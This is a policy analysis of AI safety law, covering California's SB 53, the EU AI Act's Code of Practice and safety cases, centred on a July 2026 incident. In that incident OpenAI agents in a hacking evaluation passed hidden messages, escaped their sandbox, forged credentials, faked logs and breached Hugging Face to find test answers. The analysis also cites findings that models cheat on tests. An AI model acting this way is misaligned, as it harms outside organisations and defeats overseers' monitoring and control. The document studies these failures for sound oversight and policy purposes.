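On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer reasoning before it answers. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google had promised new risk evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Asked whether it had published any, Google said that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied. It later said that additional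 evaluations had found the update safe to release.

The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model from the start. If so, people used the new model for seven days while Google pointed to a report on its predecessor. This is an inference, and the jump in scores is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because a longer-thinking mode should outscore the ordinary model even if the underlying model is the same.

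Google's promise nevertheless covered increases in performance, whatever their cause, and the increase from 31.1% to 84.6% is large. If Google ran the additional evaluations before launch, it may have done the safety work and only failed to publish it. Whether SB 53 required a new model report for Deep Think depends on facts about the underlying model that only Google had.

### What changed because of the law

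Publishing a framework was already common before SB 53. The major American developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write and follow one. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which drew on more than 100 experts from 30 countries, counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. According to Gallagher, the report concluded that the frameworks' effectiveness remains uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance are still limited.

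A company that wrote its first framework only because SB 53 required it to would be much better evidence of the law's effect. xAI was late, but its case is weak evidence. It published a draft consisting largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul and a month before Newsom signed SB 53. xAI may have hurried because the law was approaching or because it was embarrassed about missing the deadline.

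The other practices in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute also began before January 2026. OpenAI was already reporting on its models, since it refers to system cards for o3 from April 2025 and for GPT-5 from that August. It began monitoring internal use in about September 2025, extending work it had done before releasing GPT-5. The extra protections against hackers followed from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had adopted voluntarily. That is some evidence that written frameworks can change what a company does, but not much evidence on whether making them compulsory adds anything.

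The clearest products of SB 53 are the separate compliance documents, though OpenAI wrote its document for Europe as well as California. The law also allowed critics in 2026 to accuse OpenAI of acting illegally, which the company had to deny publicly. In 2025, they could complain only that xAI had ignored its own threshold. The threat of a fine may explain why OpenAI set out its reading of the framework in the system card, since a company with legal exposure has good reason to record why it left something out. If so, the law made OpenAI more open, but that would improve safety only if someone used the information to get the safeguards improved.

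The July attack suggests that nobody did so in time. Fortune reported that, after the attack, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards for internal use. The attack shows that the hazard those controls were meant to address was plausible, but the models involved were experimental, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed stronger controls in February.

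### Should the law have prescribed more?

Dean Ball, who criticised SB 1047, has defended SB 53 for leaving these choices to companies. In Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead instead of technocrats. OpenAI's trouble testing for long-range autonomy gives his argument some support. If the company that built the model had no reliable test, legislators writing in 2025 would have been unlikely to produce a good one.

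Gallagher accepts that policymakers should not write technical standards but objects to letting the regulated companies do it. In American accounting, a private board of experts writes the rules and a federal agency oversees the board, so companies do not choose the standards their auditors apply. Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to work out how to achieve them. These bodies would be under less of the pressure Karnofsky described, but they would face the same shortage of good tests, and competing for developers' business could tempt them to be lenient.

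Ball's argument is also weaker against a rule about clarity. The state could let each company decide which dangers to cover and which tests and safeguards to use, but forbid it from making a safeguard depend on an ability it cannot measure. OpenAI would then have had to set a threshold for long-range autonomy, even a crude one such as a number of hours, or apply the safeguards to every model rated High for cybersecurity until it could set one. A company might respond by removing the safeguard from its framework, which SB 53 would allow.

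## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach and the limits of incident reporting

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California, partly so that the state learns of new dangers early. The first serious test of this requirement came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of an internal evaluation and hacked another company, Hugging Face. State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. OpenAI disclosed it anyway and then tightened its safeguards at considerable cost, but there is little sign that SB 53 prompted either decision.

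### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can attack software. It had switched off the filters that stop its models from hacking for customers, to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. The agents (copies of a model working on their own) found ways to leave each other messages, reached the internet and looked for the answers.

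The agents guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between July 10 and 13, they broke into its systems, stole credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents found the shared messages and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21.

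OpenAI had received earlier warnings, according to its technical report. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 staff traced a security alert to the ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

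### Did SB 53 require a report?

The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The breach clearly falls outside three of them.

| Kind of incident | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains access to a frontier model's files, causing death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, the harm was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
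| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, OpenAI lost control but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last clause also excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stated that the law did not require a report and that it "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. That overstates the exclusion, which covers only tests meant to make a model deceive its developer. ExploitGym was meant to make models attack the software they were given, and OpenAI did not intend them to attack its own network or another company.

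Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also thought the exclusion arguably did not apply. They were less sure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Evidence of deception has since grown. OpenAI's technical report describes agents forging administrator credentials, and Mission Local reports that an outside review found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

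Arnold and Llerena thought "materially increased catastrophic risk" would be the hardest element to satisfy. The breach injured nobody and cost little, so it was far from the mass harm the law describes. But the clause concerns what an incident shows about risk and does not require any harm. SB 53's list of ways a catastrophe could happen includes a cyberattack without human oversight and a model escaping its developer's control, and this incident involved both. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" and evidence that loss of control was now possible.

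Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. That reading was defensible on the facts then public, but it became harder to defend when OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. In September the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, which is true but doesn't settle whether the law covered this one.

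A mandatory report would have added little in this case. It would have been due on August 4 and had to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI had already published more than that on July 21. Mandatory reporting matters more when a company would rather stay silent. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

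### Near misses

The breach did some damage to Hugging Face, but it was also a near miss, because it could have caused more serious harm. The agents chose Hugging Face because they thought it held the answers to their test. If they had thought a hospital's network held them, the same behaviour might have injured patients, and OpenAI would have had to report it. In either case, the state would most have needed to know that the models would attack outsiders to pass a test.

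This limit dates from September 2025, when legislators narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", in the words of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The change reduces the number of reports, but those the state still receives are mostly about events that would have made the news anyway.

The warnings inside OpenAI would have been more useful to the state than a report on the breach, if the state had received them in time. Under SB 53's 15-day limit, a report on the July 5 discovery would have been due on July 20, a week after the agents' attack on Hugging Face ended. A report on the June 27 alert would have been due on July 12, during the attack. Only a report on the events of late May, due around June 10, would have left the state time to ask questions.

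An earlier reporting duty might still have helped inside the company. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A company that must decide whether to report an event has to tell its lawyers and senior managers about it, and one of them might have asked why the test was still running.

### How broad should the duty be?

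A much broader reporting duty would also cause problems. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has found that they "routinely" try to cheat on its hardest tasks. Suppose a developer runs five million tests a year and a model exceeds its instructions in one of every 10,000. A duty to report each case would produce 500 reports a year from that company alone, and a small state office would have to find the few that mattered. The company would spend little on filing the reports, but its legal costs would be larger, since any report could start an investigation.

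A broad reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for these events. A developer discovers most of them through its own monitoring, so if it monitors half as many tests, it will have roughly half as many events to report. As in Coglianese and Lazer's model, the law therefore also has to penalise companies that fail to look.

SB 1047's final text took a middle course, defining a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. The definition did not require that anyone be hurt or that the model deceive anyone, and it made no exception for evaluations.

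Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He is probably right, although OpenAI could have argued that stealing test answers did not demonstrably raise the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Companies could make this argument under any definition based on increased risk. As Arnold and Llerena point out, officials often need a report before they can judge how much risk an incident reveals, so a law should not make that judgement a condition of reporting.

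They suggest requiring less information about more events. A company would report model theft or loss of control even if nobody was harmed, along with unexpected behaviour that reveals dangerous abilities or security failures. Companies would send only a brief notice of urgent cases first and details later, and could group less urgent cases into periodic reports. Minimum testing requirements would stop companies from avoiding reports by testing less. This seems better than either extreme, but it needs an agency that can adjust the categories as officials learn which reports are useful, and SB 53 gives no agency that power.

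Officials would also need the power to investigate. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research study the models' behaviour, but the review covered only June 26 to July 13. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. A company that volunteers for a review can set such limits, and in this case the limits excluded the warnings in May and the decision to let the test continue.

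### Would OpenAI's own framework have prevented it?

In February, OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework required safeguards for internal use of a powerful hacking model only if the model could also work alone for long periods. By July, that condition was arguably met. In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026) cited government tests showing that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, was increasingly able to sustain long and complex cyber operations.

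Whether the rule covered tests is less clear. Under the framework, test results help determine which safeguards a model needs, so a company could reasonably treat testing as separate from ordinary internal use. Because SB 53 leaves such choices to the company, OpenAI could run ExploitGym without the monitoring it used elsewhere and still follow its own reading of the framework.

Testers who want to measure a model's full hacking ability have good reason to switch off filters that make it refuse, but little reason to leave out monitoring, because monitoring that only observes the model need not lower its score. OpenAI already had software that checked the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

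That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the breach to improve its monitoring. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them. On June 27, staff had an alert, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. A framework that clearly required monitoring during tests would have made the breach less likely, but it would also have needed a rule about when to stop a test to have a good chance of preventing the breach.

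### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym tests on July 19 and blocked them entirely the next day. By July 25 it had halted all work on the research model responsible. In August it paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26.

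Its new controls address several of the failures in July:

- Stronger isolation, so that breaking into one system does not by itself give a model access to the internet.
- Monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.
- Clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.
- A 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts, after which staff are expected to pause the activity unless they have shown that the alert is false.

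The last rule would probably have changed the outcome on June 27, if OpenAI had classed that alert as severe.

OpenAI said the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research" and that the safeguards needed a meaningful amount of computing power, but it gave no dollar figure. The engineering, computing and lost research time would have been much the same if OpenAI had never written a document about the work.

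The breach explains most of these changes, but OpenAI also cited the abilities of its next model, Astra. In August it said Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyber risk, and it paused some internal work on the model until stronger security was in place. The written threshold seems to have affected what OpenAI did, but it was part of a voluntary framework, and the company might have applied it less strictly if its models had not just hacked another company.

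Legal pressure on OpenAI came from older laws. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the states also told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack. Alabama opened an investigation under its consumer protection law, and California later sued under its own older laws. These actions may have encouraged OpenAI to keep its new controls, but the company had stopped the tests and shut down the research model before the states wrote to it.

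### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 21, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It had opposed SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to require stronger security throughout development and to make developers monitor frontier models during training and testing. Developers would look for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and expose its confidential information.

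This proposal is useful because it would require developers to look for incidents, which a reporting duty alone does not. Its trigger is also much easier to apply than "materially increased catastrophic risk". It would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have covered the takeover of OpenAI's own server a week earlier, which was the better warning but exposed no secrets belonging to outsiders.

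Some people doubted OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said stricter rules could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025, when it was lobbying for fewer state rules. Kimura added that the protections might be needed anyway.

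The effect on competitors depends on whom the new duties cover. If they applied only above SB 53's $500 million revenue line, startups would be exempt, but a company just above the line would feel the cost far more than OpenAI. A rule that bound all the large developers would also let each of them be cautious with less risk of falling behind. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and doubted xAI would ever do so voluntarily.

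### What California has done

California has not yet changed SB 53. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the 2026 legislative session. In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the state still needed to ensure it received enough information about serious incidents. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Under its current reading of the law, the office could leave the Hugging Face breach out of the first summary.

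On December 7, the first day of the new session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which California's attorney general is co-sponsoring. According to Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, the bill would extend the state's rules to model development and to more companies, and place outside auditors inside the major developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that it would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 FLOP. The lower threshold strengthens Kimura's concern about smaller developers.

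Congress could still block the bill's main provisions. A bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), though nobody has formally introduced the draft.

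## The European Union: documents a regulator can check

California relies on companies to publish their safety documents and on outsiders to look for faults. In the European Union, a company sends much fuller documents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Office can demand the evidence behind the documents, test the model and fine the company. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. By early December it had asked several developers for information, but it was not known to have fined anyone or ordered any changes.

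### The duties and the Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning that they are capable enough to cause harm on a large scale across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate smaller models, as CSIS points out, which would go a long way towards meeting Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. Article 55 of the Act gives the developer four duties:

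- evaluate the model, partly by attacking it as an adversary would
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and the computers that hold it

A company can't tell from these short phrases how much testing is enough, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a voluntary code. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the detail. If a company doesn't sign, the AI Office expects it to meet the same requirements another way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Signing doesn't fully protect a company either, because under the Code's terms adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

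A company that signs must write a safety framework that sorts each main risk into measurable tiers, with at least one tier beyond what the model can already do. The framework must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when the company's models will reach the next one. The company may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then assess it again. SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds and safeguards, but has no equivalent rule against going ahead.

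### What a model report contains

The Code's model report is much more demanding than California's. It must include:

- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would fail
- all test results relevant to systemic risk, with an account of how the company ran and scored each test
- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
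- a comparison of the risks with the safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities drawn out
- the safeguards and their known limitations
- available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for using none
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

The random samples may be the most useful item. Suppose Heron's developer had tested it for biological risk with a multiple-choice quiz instead of a laboratory trial. The developer could summarize this as "an evaluation of biological capabilities", but anyone who saw five of the questions would know that the quiz hadn't tested troubleshooting. The AI Office can also ask for more samples, so the company can't rely on five that happen to look good.

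Changing the limits would be harder too. To raise its limit and release the model unchanged, Heron's developer would have to send the AI Office the new framework and its reasons for the change, and explain why a model that quadruples volunteers' success rate is acceptably safe. An official could reject that explanation, whereas California has no official whose job is to judge it.

| Document | When it is due |
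|---|---|
| Framework | Final at least two weeks before release, and with the AI Office within five business days of becoming final |
| Model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Updated report | Every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions, and before release of a deliberate change that undermines the earlier justification |
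| Report of a serious cybersecurity breach | Within five days of learning that the model was involved |
| Report of a death | Within ten days of learning that the model was involved |

The main weakness in this timetable is that a company can submit its model report on the day of release. It does not need the AI Office's approval, so if its reasoning is poor, customers will probably be using the model before an official finds out.

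### What the Commission can do with the reports

Since August 2 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require a company to correct a problem. Before then, access depended on companies' goodwill. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports a three-month delay in getting that access. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out how developers must give access, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

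The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. In the earlier example, a fine of just over $96 million, about 0.5% of turnover, was enough to stop such a company from skipping a test. The fines are large enough to deter even the biggest developers if they believe the Commission will impose them.

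The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) explains that only some developers received them because the Commission had already held close discussions with others. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

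That question had become urgent over the summer. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The power to make such requests is the clearest advantage so far over publication alone, since a member of the public who finds a company's documents inadequate can only complain.

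On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The breaches also show how reporting rules differ between the EU and California. The Code covers serious cyberattacks even if nobody is hurt. On July 20, OpenAI connected the Hugging Face intrusion to its own tests, so it would have had until July 25 to report it. California officials concluded that OpenAI owed them no report. OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, according to coverage linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European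 Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the notice followed OpenAI's public statement of July 21.

A formal case might still fail because the Act exempts research. Some lawyers think this puts the tests outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code partly supports this view because it covers a model's whole life, including development before release. But OpenAI could reasonably argue that rules for models on the market don't apply to the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, and a court may have to decide. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen maintains the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents.

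### Who signed

By August 2025, the companies that had signed the whole Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow approvals and expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It thought other parts would harm innovation and called the copyright rules overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, were not on the first list of signatories.

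xAI's choice suggests that the safety paperwork was not what it minded most. Signing that chapter did not make xAI stick to its own rules, though. Within weeks it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored well above the dishonesty limit in its own framework. Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty is harder to accept as a reason for refusing, because a company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy Article 55 and has less guidance on how to do it. The complaint that the Code goes further than the Act has more substance. For example, Article 55 does not mention five random samples or a six-monthly update.

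### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates of the AI Act's cost concern its rules for "high-risk" applications, rather than the rules discussed here. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that complying would cost a supplier €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk application worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It relied on a study that multiplied the working time each requirement would take by the cost of labour. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, extrapolated from the Commission's analysis that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years.

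Those figures apply to uses such as software that screens job applicants. Legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models after the 2021 proposal, so the €31 billion figure does not include the cost of complying with the Code. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which the figure does cover, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

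There are few estimates of what it costs to comply with the safety chapter itself. For example, 25 full-time staff at $400,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 2% for one that takes in $500 million. The number of staff is a guess, and the total leaves out the cost of security, outside evaluators and any delay to a release. A company that already runs these tests would pay only for the additional work. Under the Code, small and medium-sized firms can write less detailed reports.

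### Companies still judge their own risks

A company that signs the Code chooses its own tiers and decides when a risk is acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Code specifies where a company must explain itself but lets the company decide what counts as an adequate explanation. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra describes a test of the model's abilities in which OpenAI counted refusals of dangerous tasks as successes, assuming that the model could have done the tasks. This was a cautious choice, but another company could count refusals as failures, which would make its model look much safer. Martino Lena proposes that the regulator maintain a public list of the points where such judgements arise, so that the AI Office could compare companies' decisions.

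The Code's drafters justify the flexibility by calling the search for the most effective safety methods "an evolving challenge", the same reason Coglianese and Lazer give for letting firms plan. The Commission doesn't have to accept a company's judgement. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could require safeguards and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These powers are a good check in principle, but the Commission has not publicly rejected any company's justification, so nobody outside knows how weak a justification it would accept.

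The rule that tiers must be measurable could prevent some evasion. A regulator applying the Code could reasonably have told OpenAI in February to set a threshold for long-range autonomy before making safeguards depend on it. OpenAI had already signed the Code, but the Commission could not enforce the Act for another six months.

### Reports the public can't read

The AI Office receives the full model report, while the public gets a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Critics outside the company would therefore have less information. The Midas Project built its case against OpenAI from a system card, which it could not have done if the card had been confidential.

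Some secrecy makes sense, because a full account of a filter's weaknesses would help people get around it, and companies will disclose more if their rivals can't read it. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, with an exception for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

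These measures let outsiders check the model but not the regulator. The Commission did not even name the companies that received its August requests. California's publication rules help because a company covered by both laws faces public criticism as well as review by an official with the full file.

### Whether the AI Office can keep up

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that 40 people across the whole office worked on AI safety.

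That is probably enough people to read the reports. If ten developers each sent six reports and updates a year, the unit would have fewer than two per person. Checking the reports is much harder. OpenAI's testers spent 3,526 hours trying to get past a single safeguard on GPT-5.3-Codex. In a year, thirty-six people working 1,700 hours each could run about 17 tests of that size if they did nothing else.

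The European Commission responds that it can bring in outside help. Its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a panel of 60 independent experts, who can advise on evaluations and alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The panel held a special meeting on loss of control in October. But most of its members have academic jobs, so they can't replace 60 full-time staff. The EU's cybersecurity agency also assists, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser. The office can also concentrate on the few reports that look worst, and the random samples should help it find them. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, which would give officials better information but require many more officials.

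### Has any company acted differently?

There is no public evidence that any developer has changed a test, a safeguard or a release date because of the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the Code's third draft, measure by measure, with what leading companies had already promised or done. Repeating the comparison could provide better evidence by showing which practices appeared afterwards, but researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as California's law or the July breach.

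OpenAI's conduct before that breach is evidence against the Code. The company had signed it a year earlier, committing to manage risks during development as well as after release, yet it ran ExploitGym without its usual monitoring. However, if the research exemption covers such tests, the Act may not have required OpenAI to do anything differently.

The record since August 2 is too short to show what enforcement can do, and some of enforcement's effects may stay hidden. For example, a developer might add a test after a question from the AI Office without either announcing it. The Commission could publish a yearly count of such changes without naming the companies, which would give outsiders some evidence without revealing any safeguard's weaknesses.

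## Safety cases: the Nimrod aircraft and frontier AI

The European Code requires a developer to justify treating its model's risks as acceptable. British regulators have demanded similar justifications from nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms for decades. Engineers call such a justification a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers are now borrowing the method, but its record in engineering is mixed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan even though its safety case had been completed and independently reviewed. The lawyer who investigated the disaster still wanted to keep safety cases.

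### How a safety case works

People writing a safety case start with one claim about the whole system, then break it into smaller claims that would together make it true. They continue until each claim is small enough to support with evidence, such as a test result or an inspection record. At each step, they must also explain why the evidence supports the claim. According to the Health Foundation, a British charity that looked at using safety cases in hospitals, the whole case has to show that someone has identified all the risks, put suitable controls in place and set up ways to check that the controls keep working.

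For the hypothetical model Heron, after its developer has retrained it and added a filter, the top claim might be that releasing it does not make it much easier for an amateur to produce a biological weapon. Four smaller claims could support this:

| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows how Heron could help such a person | A list of hazards drawn up with biologists | The biologists may have missed one |
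| Heron now helps little more than a search engine | 4 of 20 volunteers succeeded with Heron, 3 of 20 with a search engine | Twenty is a small number |
| Users can rarely get past the filter | Outside testers' attempts over three weeks | Real users have longer |
| The company would notice a failure and fix it | Monitoring records and timed drills | Staff know when a drill is coming |

The trial is too small to establish the second claim. The company's framework bars a model only if it more than doubles the search engine's 15% success rate, so the limit is 30%. Four of the 20 volunteers using Heron succeeded, which is under the limit, but the 95% confidence interval for Heron's true success rate runs from about 6% to 44%. A model report could give both results without defending the sample size. In a safety case, the company would have to argue that 4 out of 20 is good enough, and a reviewer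 could disagree and ask for 200 volunteers. If 40 of those succeeded, the interval would narrow to about 15% to 26%, which is entirely below the limit.

A safety case can easily leave out the argument linking its evidence to its claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published AI template that goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack".

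A safety case also differs from a safety framework, which is a company's policy for all its models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal, suggests that developers could write a safety case for each system to explain how they followed their framework, including its more subjective parts. If OpenAI had done this for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it would have had to argue in full that the model lacked long-range autonomy, instead of relying on substitute tests and its experts' opinion.

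### The Nimrod's safety case

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft based on the Comet airliner. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand province after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave published his findings on the accident in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

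The danger was decades old. Manufacturers had fitted the hot pipe in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. In September 2002, new regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft, to catch such hazards before they killed anyone. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence wrote the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

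BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230, listed as H73, was in both groups. The new duty had therefore led to the right danger being listed, but nobody finished analysing it. BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left unresolved. The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and later rated H73 "Tolerable".

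The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weak evidence of safety because the fleet was ageing and the RAF was using it more heavily. There had also been leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and in November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

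QinetiQ, the independent reviewer, should have caught the gaps in BAE's work. Instead it sent a poorly briefed representative to the key handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the Nimrod safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that the document was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

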